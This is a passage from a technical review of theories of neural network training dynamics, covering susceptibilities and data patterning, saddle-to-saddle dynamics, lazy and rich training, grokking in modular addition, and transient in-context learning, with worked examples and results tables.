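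The new data can also be a single token in a single context. A negative susceptibility then means that changes to the component that hurt the model overall also tend to make this token less likely, so the component probably helps predict it. A positive one suggests that the component suppresses the token. In the three-million-weight language model, the largest differences between tokens reflected how strongly the heads as a whole promoted or suppressed them. The next largest separated the induction circuit from the other heads, which confirmed that Baker and colleagues could recover a known circuit.

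*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement at four checkpoints. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The paper arranged these points on a flat map using UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbours together. The result looked like a long, thin body. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed, the body thickened and repeated phrases moved to one side of it.

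While exploring the map, Wang and colleagues also found a fin made up of spaces and other blank characters, which the theory had not predicted. A token's distance along the fin increased with the number of blank characters before it, sometimes hundreds. The model seems to have learned to count them, although the researchers could not explain how.

The same layout appeared in four training runs with different starting weights and data order, even though the heads that took on roles such as induction differed between runs. This suggests that the data and architecture determine the overall organisation more than they determine each head's role. However, all four runs used the same tokeniser, which produces an unusual number of separate space tokens. UMAP can also distort distances, so the researchers relied only on large features of the map.

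In *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. This time they looked for clusters in the full set of measurements instead of on a flat map, and found 510. An asterisk fell into one group of clusters when it meant multiplication and another when it marked formatting. Different letters shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign.

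About half of the clusters matched features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate tool that breaks activations down into a small number of active features. This agreement suggests that the clusters reflect something in the models and not just the method, though the features came from a larger Pythia model. Gordon and colleagues also argue that clusters should form because tokens that follow their contexts for similar statistical reasons should have similar susceptibilities. The argument did not predict which clusters they would find. Because they studied finished models, the clusters also don't show when the structure formed.

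### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities show how a change in data alters a network, researchers should be able to work backwards from a desired alteration to the data that would produce it. For small changes, the relationship is linear:

dμ = χ dh, so dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here dμ is the desired change in the measured structure, dh is the change in the data, and χ is now a table with one row per component and one column per piece of data. The pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the smallest of the data changes that come closest to producing dμ. *Patterning* reports two main tests of this idea, both with predictions made before retraining.

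The first test targeted the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter model. The researchers used susceptibilities to pick out the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then multiplied those tokens' weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With multipliers of 2 and 4, they formed sooner. Models trained with a multiplier of 1 usually had one induction head, while those trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

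The results match the prediction, but almost any theory would predict that a network stops forming induction heads if it no longer learns from the patterns those heads predict. The experiment is better evidence that susceptibilities identify the right tokens than that free energy governs training.

The second test is harder to explain without the theory. A transformer had to decide whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could therefore answer every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting, and its answers on the omitted strings showed which method it used. Since both solutions fit the training data perfectly, the formula favours the one with the lower LLC.

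The researchers measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and designed two sets of extra examples. One set contained correctly nested strings with two extra closing parentheses, such as "(())))", and was meant to raise the LLC of the nesting solution. The other contained strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and was meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Both solutions reject all of these strings, so the extra examples don't directly reveal which rule is intended.

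They then trained 100 new models on each version of the data and tested them on the omitted strings, where checking nesting gives a score near 1 and counting gives a score near 0.

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | More counting | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | More nesting | 0.497 |

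Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and in the first, all 100 models learned to count. But only the first worked as planned. The almost nested strings raised the nesting solution's LLC and barely changed the counting solution's. The almost equal strings were expected to raise the counting solution's LLC, but they lowered both LLCs, and lowered the nesting solution's more. In both cases, the solution whose LLC fell relative to the other became more common, as the formula implies, so the error was in predicting how the data would change the LLC. The researchers suggest that the added examples may have been too large a change for an approximation that holds only for very small ones.

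## Gradient-descent dynamics: structure added one piece at a time

Singular learning theory compares solutions but doesn't describe when or how a training run moves from one to the next. Theories of gradient-descent dynamics start from the update rule instead. In the best-developed version, a network whose weights begin near zero starts close to a saddle point. It leaves along the direction in which the weights grow fastest, gains a piece of structure, and slows down again near another saddle point. Researchers can derive this process, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in detail for a few small networks, but they don't yet know how widely it applies beyond them.

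### One mode at a time

The simplest case is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, whose output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the loss depends on the product of two matrices, so the weights change nonlinearly during training. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the full course of training for a special class of starting weights.

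They assumed that the input components are uncorrelated and vary equally. The data then affect training only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, which splits into modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode connects an input pattern v to an output pattern u with strength s. In a table of living things and their properties, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

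If each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, the modes never interfere. Only two numbers per mode then change: a, the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b, the weight from there to the output pattern. With infinitely small training steps, a limit called gradient flow, they follow

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

This is the two-weight network described earlier, with s as the target instead of 1. The difference a² − b² never changes, so weights that start equal stay equal. If p is the product ab, then

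dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

While p is small it grows exponentially, at a rate of 2s, and it levels off as it approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = s / (1 + (s/p₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

It reaches half its final height at

t = ln(s/p₀ − 1) / (2s)

Suppose the data contain two modes with strengths 3 and 1, both products start at 0.001, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The strong mode is then half learned at t = 1.33 and the weak one at t = 3.45.

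| Time | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 3.00 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The loss hardly moves at first, drops as the network learns the strong mode, and then slows just below 0.5, the loss of a network that has learned only the strong mode. It slows because training is passing a saddle point. The strong mode already fits, and the weak mode's two weights are still so small that each gives the other almost no gradient.

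The slowdown in this example is closer to a gentle slope than a plateau, because the starting product of 0.001 isn't very small. The strong mode takes 0.73 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final height, and the weak one takes 2.20, however small they start. Smaller starting weights lengthen only the wait before the rise. With a starting product of one millionth, the modes reach half their final height at t = 2.49 and t = 6.91, and the loss stays between 0.48 and 0.50 from t = 3.5 to t = 5. With a starting product of 0.1, they reach half height at t = 0.56 and t = 1.10. The weak mode is already 23 percent learned when the strong one is at 41 percent, so the two drops in loss merge.

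Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulated networks that learned 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights, without cleanly separated modes, still followed the formula's curves well. So did a network with a nonlinear (tanh) activation, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

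### Lazy and rich training

Large initial weights do more than blur the plateaus. They can let a network fit its data while its features stay almost as they were at random initialisation. Near the starting weights θ₀, the output is roughly linear in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

If the weights stay close enough to θ₀ throughout training for this approximation to hold, the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) act as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how the network combines them. This is called lazy training. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

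The two-weight network can do either. If its output is ab − 100 and both weights start at 10, the output starts at zero. To reach a target of 1, each weight only has to grow from 10 to about 10.05. The error shrinks exponentially from the first step, with no plateau. In the ordinary version, weights that start at 0.01 have to grow a hundredfold to reach the same target.

Any theory of how internal structure forms has to concern the rich regime, because in the lazy limit the hidden features remain essentially random. The difference also affects what a network can learn. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, note that some functions are learnable in the rich regime but not in the lazy one. They also list several ways into the rich regime besides small initial weights: large learning rates, noisy training, a penalty on large weights, and long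 training with the cross-entropy loss that language models use. A network can therefore learn features without ever having started near a saddle point. (A late move from lazy to rich training is also one proposed explanation of grokking.)

### From modes to neurons and attention heads

Modes make sense only for linear networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) replaces them with units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads.

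Every point where a narrow network's gradient is zero has a counterpart in every wider network. Copying a neuron and dividing its outgoing weight between the original and the copy widens the network but leaves its output unchanged and its gradient at zero. In the wider network, the point is usually a saddle, because the extra neuron adds a direction in which the loss decreases.

Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical throughout training. A wide network with such duplicates behaves like a narrower one. The weights for which these neurons match form an invariant manifold, a set that gradient flow never leaves once inside. When training moves from one saddle to the next, the weights stay close to the invariant manifold for networks with one more effective unit, and end near a point where that larger network would have zero gradient.

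"Simple" then means that the architecture can express the function with few units, so its meaning varies:

| Architecture | What increases from one saddle to the next |
|---|---|
| Linear network | Rank, the number of independent modes |
| ReLU network | Number of kinks in the function |
| Convolutional network | Number of kernels |
| Self-attention | Number of heads |

Why training adds units one at a time depends on the architecture. In a linear network, the cause is the data. The strongest mode in the data grows fastest in every neuron, so all the neurons line up with it. In linear self-attention (attention without the softmax step), the cause is the initial weights. A head's contribution depends on a product of its value, key and query weights, so a head that starts with larger weights grows disproportionately faster.

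A rough model of that growth is dv/dt = v². If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the larger reaches 1 at t = 99, when the smaller is still at 0.038. Under ordinary exponential growth, the smaller would be at 0.8 when the larger reached 1.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham used this difference to make predictions, which their simulations confirmed. Adding heads shortens the plateaus in linear attention, because the gap between the most favorably initialized head and the next is smaller when there are more heads. Adding neurons to a linear network has little effect. Making all the modes equally strong removes every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shortens the plateaus in linear attention. Many theories allow for plateaus, so these contrasts are better evidence for the mechanism than the plateaus themselves.

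They also trained a linear network from large, low-rank weights with a small random disturbance, rather than from weights near zero. The loss dropped at once, and the plateaus came later. When the starting rank was exactly what the task needed, the loss fell smoothly and exponentially, even though the network found the low-rank solution typical of rich training. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't prove that training was lazy.

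The account requires the network to start near a region with too few effective units, and to stay near a region with only a few more as it escapes. Networks with large random weights fail the first requirement, and tanh networks can fail the second. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the neurons initially align as they would in a linear network. As the weights grow, the neurons reach the curved part of tanh, and those with proportional weights no longer act as one. Nothing then guides the network towards the next saddle, and Zhang, Saxe and Latham doubt that tanh networks follow this pattern in general. The good match that Saxe and colleagues found for tanh in 2013 may be largely due to their choice of task.

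The resting points and invariant regions have been proved to exist in deep networks as well as two-layer ones. The motion between them has been analyzed only in two-layer networks, where the growth near zero is proved and the later steps rest on a similar but less formal argument. For this motion in deep networks, there are only simulations and a conjecture.

### Attention that learns regression one direction at a time

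In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case in which this theory identifies what each component learns. They trained linear attention on the in-context regression task described earlier, with a new rule for every sequence. Memorising rules therefore could not help these models, as it could the transformers that Carroll and colleagues trained on a fixed list of rules.

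Many theoretical papers merge the key and query weights of each attention head into a single matrix. With this design, the loss stayed flat and then dropped once. The model is provably equivalent to a two-layer linear network with a single output number, which has only one mode to learn and therefore only one drop in loss.

Real transformers keep the key and query weights separate. When each head had one key vector and one query vector, the model learned the directions in which the inputs vary one by one, starting with the direction of largest variance. In one experiment, the variances along these directions were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The theory gives loss plateaus at about 1.00, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 before a final value of 0.14, and the simulated runs followed these levels closely. At each drop in loss, one head's key and query weights grew and turned towards a new direction.

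The time needed to learn a direction is proportional to 1/λ², where λ is its variance, so the weakest of the four directions takes about 16 times as long to learn as the strongest. If training stopped at a plateau, the model would implement principal component regression, which fits the rule using only the directions learned so far. By the end of training, both designs implement ordinary least-squares regression.

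Small design choices changed the number of steps in the loss curve. With eight input directions and four key-query pairs per head, the loss had clear plateaus only when the model had learned none or four of the directions. The four pairs in a head share one value weight. Once that weight has grown for the first pair, it enlarges the gradients for the other three, so they then grow quickly.

The list of resting points is exact, but the time course relies on an assumption about the form of the weights, which the researchers based on simulations and supporting calculations. The evidence for softmax attention comes only from simulations, which also showed one drop with merged weights and several with separate ones.

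### Leaving zero in a deep network

Depth makes the first saddle much harder to leave. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, measure the delay for networks with smooth activations such as tanh or GELU. Suppose the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size. For a simple chain of weights, the small ones grow according to

dw/dt = κΓ w^(r−1)

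Here κ is the product of the ordinary-sized weights, and Γ is the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and target. With κΓ = 1, the time for w to reach 0.1 is:

| Number of small layers | Starting at 0.01 | Starting at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

Rawal and DeWeese proved that the wait depends on ε in the same way in full nonlinear networks, as long as Γ isn't zero. The exponent depends on the number of small layers, not the total depth. This fits Saxe and colleagues' earlier finding that very deep linear networks can learn almost as quickly as shallow ones from suitable starting weights.

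Rawal and DeWeese tested the theory on real images. They set one constant using a single condition on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The theory then predicted escape times well for other targets and starting scales, and for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. The predictions also held when they trained with finite steps and random batches.

One of their results conflicts with the idea that structure is added one piece at a time. When the network has a single output and the target contains several features, the features all start growing together, in proportions fixed by the data. This is because, while the weights are near zero, the network responds only to the average of the input multiplied by the target, which is a single vector. Two features that pull this vector in opposite directions can nearly cancel, which delays the escape of both from zero. The theorem covers only the first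 escape, so later steps could still separate the features.

For ReLU networks, Bantzis and colleagues proved that the fastest way out of the origin makes the deeper layers approximately rank one. At layer ℓ, the share of squared weight outside the leading direction is at most

8c ℓ^(−1/2) / (1 − c ℓ^(−1/2))

where c depends on the data and the speed of escape. This is a weak guarantee at realistic depths. If c is 1, the bound falls below 100 percent only after layer 81, and below 10 percent only after layer 6,561. Real layers may be much closer to rank one than the bound requires, but the theorem doesn't establish it. It also describes the fastest escape direction, which a given run may not take.

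Early layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues constructed a small dataset for which the best escape has a rank-two first layer followed by rank-one layers. They conjecture that the "bottleneck rank" grows at later saddles. This is the smallest number k for which the network's function can be written as a map into k dimensions followed by a map from those dimensions to the output.

### After the first saddle

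What happens next is known mostly from observation. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied saddle points where some neurons are active and the others have incoming and outgoing weights of zero. They proved that a training run starting close enough to such a point stays near it for a long time. Meanwhile, the inactive neurons' tiny weights settle into a fixed direction, much as all the weights do near the origin.

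In their experiments, the network then escaped the saddle and approached another of the same kind, with a new group of neurons active. They could not prove that this happens, and they describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout a deep network's training as an open problem.

They turned the idea into a training method called neuron pursuit. It begins with one neuron in each layer, trains until the loss stops improving, adds a neuron with weights chosen to mimic an escape, and trains again. Its success in their experiments shows that a network can learn by adding neurons in this way, but it is not evidence that ordinary training does so.

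### Ordinary practice

Engineers usually choose initial weights that keep signals at roughly constant strength from layer to layer, but Rawal and DeWeese had to use smaller weights in some layers to create their long plateaus. Zhang, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that practical initialisations often fall between lazy and rich training. Their intermediate runs had loss curves that mixed an exponential decline with S-shaped drops, and they point to similar curves from language models forming induction heads. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found that at intermediate scales the plateaus become less distinct, but the network still learns roughly from simple to complex. If that holds widely, the theory predicts the order of learning more reliably than the plateaus.

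Assuming continuous time seems to be a smaller problem, at least for the first escape. When both weights of the two-weight network start at 0.01, with a loss of (ab − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers 0.2 units of time. The formula then puts the half-way point at step 23, and the actual run passes it between steps 24 and 25. But gradient flow leaves out the effects of large steps and noise, which can push a network into rich training by themselves. Most large models are also trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight.

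The assumptions about data are harder to defend. Most proofs need inputs that are nearly orthogonal, very high-dimensional or linearly separable. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a bias towards simple solutions in two-layer networks without these conditions, but it doesn't specify which features the networks learn.

Some targets also require a network to discover several inputs at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, measure this with the "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs that must be discovered together. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to those already found. The last term alone has a leap of 3. They conjecture that training time grows as d² for a leap of 1 or 2 and as d³ for a leap of 3, where d is the number of inputs. For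 d = 100, d² is ten thousand and d³ is a million. They proved a version of this for some functions learned by two-layer networks, under extra conditions on training.

A parity is a product of several inputs that are each +1 or −1. It has no linear correlation with any one of them, so Γ is zero and the escape law doesn't apply. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) found that a network needs only a few neurons to compute a parity of a few inputs, but can need a far more varied set to discover from noisy gradients which inputs matter. Complexity could therefore rise during learning and fall afterwards, as it did in some of the LLC curves that Hoogland and colleagues measured. A theory in which training only adds units is incomplete, but the saddle account is compatible with this finding if it counts only units that affect the output, because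 the neurons that make discovery possible may contribute little to it.

Simon and colleagues defend the use of small initial weights and solvable networks by comparing them to the hydrogen atom in physics, a simple case that builds intuition for harder ones. They also want the theory's interim assumptions to follow eventually from first principles. That work has barely begun for transformers. Zhang, Saxe and Latham can't yet say which layers gain a unit when a deep network moves to a more complex solution. They suggest that a transformer might even gain whole layers at a time, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream.

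## Competition between solutions: grokking and in-context strategies

In the competition account, a network develops rival solutions side by side until training determines which one controls the output, rather than building one solution out of pieces as in saddle-to-saddle theories. The best-studied example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. Accuracy on held-out problems often rose sharply long after training accuracy had reached 100 percent.

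### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network soon fitted the training pairs but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs.

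The finished network turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, each number a has an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of the angles for both inputs, and the attention and MLP layers combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then scores each candidate answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over several frequencies w. Every cosine is 1 for the correct answer, so that answer gets the highest score.

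For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. At frequency 14, the angles for 60 and 70 are 156 and 242 degrees. Their sum is 398 degrees, which is the same as 38 degrees, the angle for 17. One frequency is not enough to separate 17 clearly from other answers, because the angle for 25 is only three degrees away. The network used the five frequencies in the table below, which weights them equally.

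| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's actual scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing all frequencies except those five lowered it by 70 percent. Other networks can solve the same task differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes transformers that use either a clock-like algorithm or a less familiar one called "Pizza".

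### Memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could measure the two solutions separately across the training checkpoints. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the general circuit works alone. Excluded loss removes only those frequencies and is computed on the training pairs, so it measures how well the network does by memorisation.

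| Period | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network came to rely on the general circuit even for pairs it had already memorised. Test loss stayed high until clean-up, when the network removed the memorised solution. The circuit therefore formed gradually and well before the jump in test performance. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and faster during clean-up, which suggests that weight decay drove both phases. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

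Both measures depend on the final frequencies, so researchers can calculate them only after reverse-engineering the trained network. Nanda and colleagues add that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

### Efficient circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the general circuit to win. Their networks minimise

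loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the size, or norm, of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, but greater confidence usually takes larger weights, which the second term penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Even after two circuits both fit the training data, training can still reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

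Grokking then requires a general circuit that is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with two lookup tables in place of circuits, and it produced grokking when both conditions held. The general table never took over when they made it less efficient, and the delay in generalisation disappeared when both tables learned at the same speed.

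The argument also implies a critical data size, because each new training example adds something to memorise, whereas the general circuit already handles it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs a squared norm of 200 to reach some level of confidence, and memorisation needs 0.1 per example. Memorisation then needs a smaller squared norm than the general circuit only below 2,000 examples. Weight decay multiplies both squared norms by the same factor, so changing its strength should not move this threshold.

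Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which have no rule to learn. As the data set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks with only the general circuit did not.

Varma and colleagues then took networks that had generalised perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. If the general circuit had become the less efficient one, further training should replace it. Below a certain data size, test accuracy did fall nearly to zero, and this threshold was almost the same whatever the strength of weight decay. They call this ungrokking. Networks usually forget when they learn new material, but here the researchers only removed examples.

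Close to the critical size, training might also produce a mixture of the two circuits. Out of 200 runs, at least six ended with middling accuracy, including one at 83 percent. This partial grokking supports the theory less than ungrokking does, because the theory is also consistent with one circuit taking over completely. The theory also doesn't explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn.

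### Grokking while the weights grow

Efficiency can't be the whole explanation, because some networks grok without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on modular addition and on a quadratic function of a single hidden direction in the input. They used plain gradient descent with no penalty on the weights. Both networks grokked, and their weights grew as they did so. A preference for smaller weights can't explain this late growth.

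They argue that the network starts in the lazy regime and enters the rich one late. In the quadratic task, the network's initial features express linear functions much more easily than quadratic ones, so it first fits the training data largely with a linear function, which makes predictions on new inputs worse. Later its neurons turn towards the hidden direction, and test loss falls. With D input dimensions, fixed features need about D² examples to generalise, while learned features need a number roughly proportional to D. Between these amounts, the network can generalise only if it changes its features.

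Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant. Smaller constants removed the delay in the quadratic task, in handwritten digit classification and in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. In that transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising the output constant from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Weight decay may therefore matter partly because it pushes a network out of lazy training.

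This account also has gaps. The transformer still grokked even though its loss quickly departed from what lazy training predicts, so Kumar and colleagues call their mechanism sufficient but not necessary. Ungrokking is also hard to explain this way, because a network that has learned good features has already left the lazy phase. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent has a built-in regularising effect that adds to weight decay. That could reconcile the two sets of results, but in Kumar and colleagues' networks the effect would have to favour something other than small weights.

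### Grokking without time

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) describes the network at the end of training and leaves out the path it took to get there. Rubin and colleagues add noise to gradient descent and run it until the distribution of the weights stops changing, at which point the weights are samples from a Bayesian posterior. In their theory, the transition happens when the posterior switches from one solution to another as the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network changes.

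They track how much each neuron's weights overlap with the direction that determines the target. With little data, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. Beyond a threshold, some neurons' overlaps are near 1 while the rest stay near zero, much as droplets form in a vapour. With even more data, all the neurons specialise. Physicists call this a first-order transition because the new state is already distinct from the old one when it appears.

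Simulated networks agreed well with the calculated distribution of overlaps, and the transition became sharper as the networks grew. The networks began to learn a cubic part of the target from 3,000 examples, whereas an infinitely wide network with fixed features would have needed about 500,000. Rubin and colleagues explain why features can change abruptly, but not why a network fits its training data long before it generalises. Their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance, and an equilibrium theory can't describe a delay.

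### How long the delay lasts

Theories from 2025 and 2026 mostly elaborate on the lazy-to-rich account or try to predict how long the delay lasts. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a network that converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one.

If weight decay drives the drift, the drift's speed should depend on the learning rate η multiplied by the weight decay λ, since weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) equates the grokking delay with the time the weights take to shrink from the large values of the memorising solution to the smaller values of the general one. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a similar law for linear models, in which the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where β is the optimiser's momentum. At Nanda and colleagues'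 settings, weight decay alone would halve the weights in about 693 steps, but circuit formation took 8,000. Weights in a real network evidently shrink much more slowly, presumably because they must also keep fitting the data.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) brings the two accounts together. Weight decay leaves a small error on the training data after memorisation, and the network goes on learning features. In a grid of 84 by 90 settings of learning rate and weight decay, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to their product, as the theory predicts. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found weaker effects across 384 configurations:

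T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

Here T is the time to generalise, H is the network's width and D is the amount of data. Doubling both η and λ would make generalisation four times faster under the inverse-product law, but only about 2.2 times faster under this fit. The fit explains 73 percent of the variance, so it is better to treat these exponents as averages over one set of networks than as constants.

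*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested the competition idea more directly, also with mixed results. It compared the model size at which grokking began with the size at which memorisation and generalisation should take equally long. When the researchers varied weight decay, they could determine both sizes in only 19 of 42 cases. In those cases, adding the predicted size to weight decay and the modulus did not usefully improve predictions of the size at which grokking began.

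Researchers still dispute whether large weights cause the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* proves that, under regularised training, grokking requires the memorising solution to have a larger norm than the generalising one. In its tests on a parity task, the memorising solution had the smaller norm and, consistent with the theorem, none of the 15 runs showed a delay. The theorem does not cover Kumar and colleagues' networks, which had no regularisation. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the norm's causal role unclear. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reports a model in which delayed generalisation can persist without weight decay, although regularisation determines whether the model can reach a given test performance. The evidence suggests that more than one mechanism can delay generalisation, and that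 weight decay often sets its timing.

### When the general strategy fades

A general solution sometimes gives way to a specialised one during training, as in the regression transformers described earlier. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of reversal in a classification task. Each input contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character had the same label throughout training. A transformer could therefore copy the label from the context (in-context learning) or memorise every character's label (in-weights learning).

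To test for copying, the researchers replaced the usual labels with randomly assigned 0s and 1s, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined over millions of steps, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked.

Singh and colleagues describe this shift from copying to memorisation as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, since the model moves from a more general solution to a less general one. A moderate penalty on large weights stopped the decline in copying for as long as they trained the model. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of labels, as the efficiency argument would lead us to expect. Without the penalty, memorisation may replace copying because attention never matches two images perfectly,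 so copying leaves a slightly higher loss.

The researchers suspected that memorisation and copying compete for room in the residual stream. Wider models did copy better and lose the ability more slowly. When the researchers trained models on data that allowed only one strategy, extra width consistently helped memorisation but not copying. The benefit to copying in the main experiment therefore probably came from reduced competition.

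### Rivals that share parts

Competition explains why copying declines but not why it appears. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. They found that the model's final strategy was a hybrid of memorisation and context use. The model had memorised which label belonged to each character, but it could use this knowledge only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the context. They tested the balance between this hybrid and copying by swapping the two labels in the context. A model that copies gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid gives the label it learned in training.

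Both strategies use the same second-layer heads to copy a label to the output. For in-context copying, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, which links each label to the image before it. As the hybrid takes over, those heads attend to their own position instead. The researchers confirmed this by combining layers from different checkpoints. At every checkpoint after the circuit first formed, replacing the second layer with its end-of-training version made little difference to the model's behaviour. Freezing the first layer stopped the change of strategy.

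Sharing the second layer helps copying develop. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every sequence, only copying could work, yet the model got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a model that had finished training on the original data. A second layer from a model that had learned only the hybrid also helped, but only if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier versions had not developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialised.

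The researchers captured this mixture of cooperation and competition in a small model with four vectors:

L = (‖A⊗B⊗C − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖D⊗B⊗C − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

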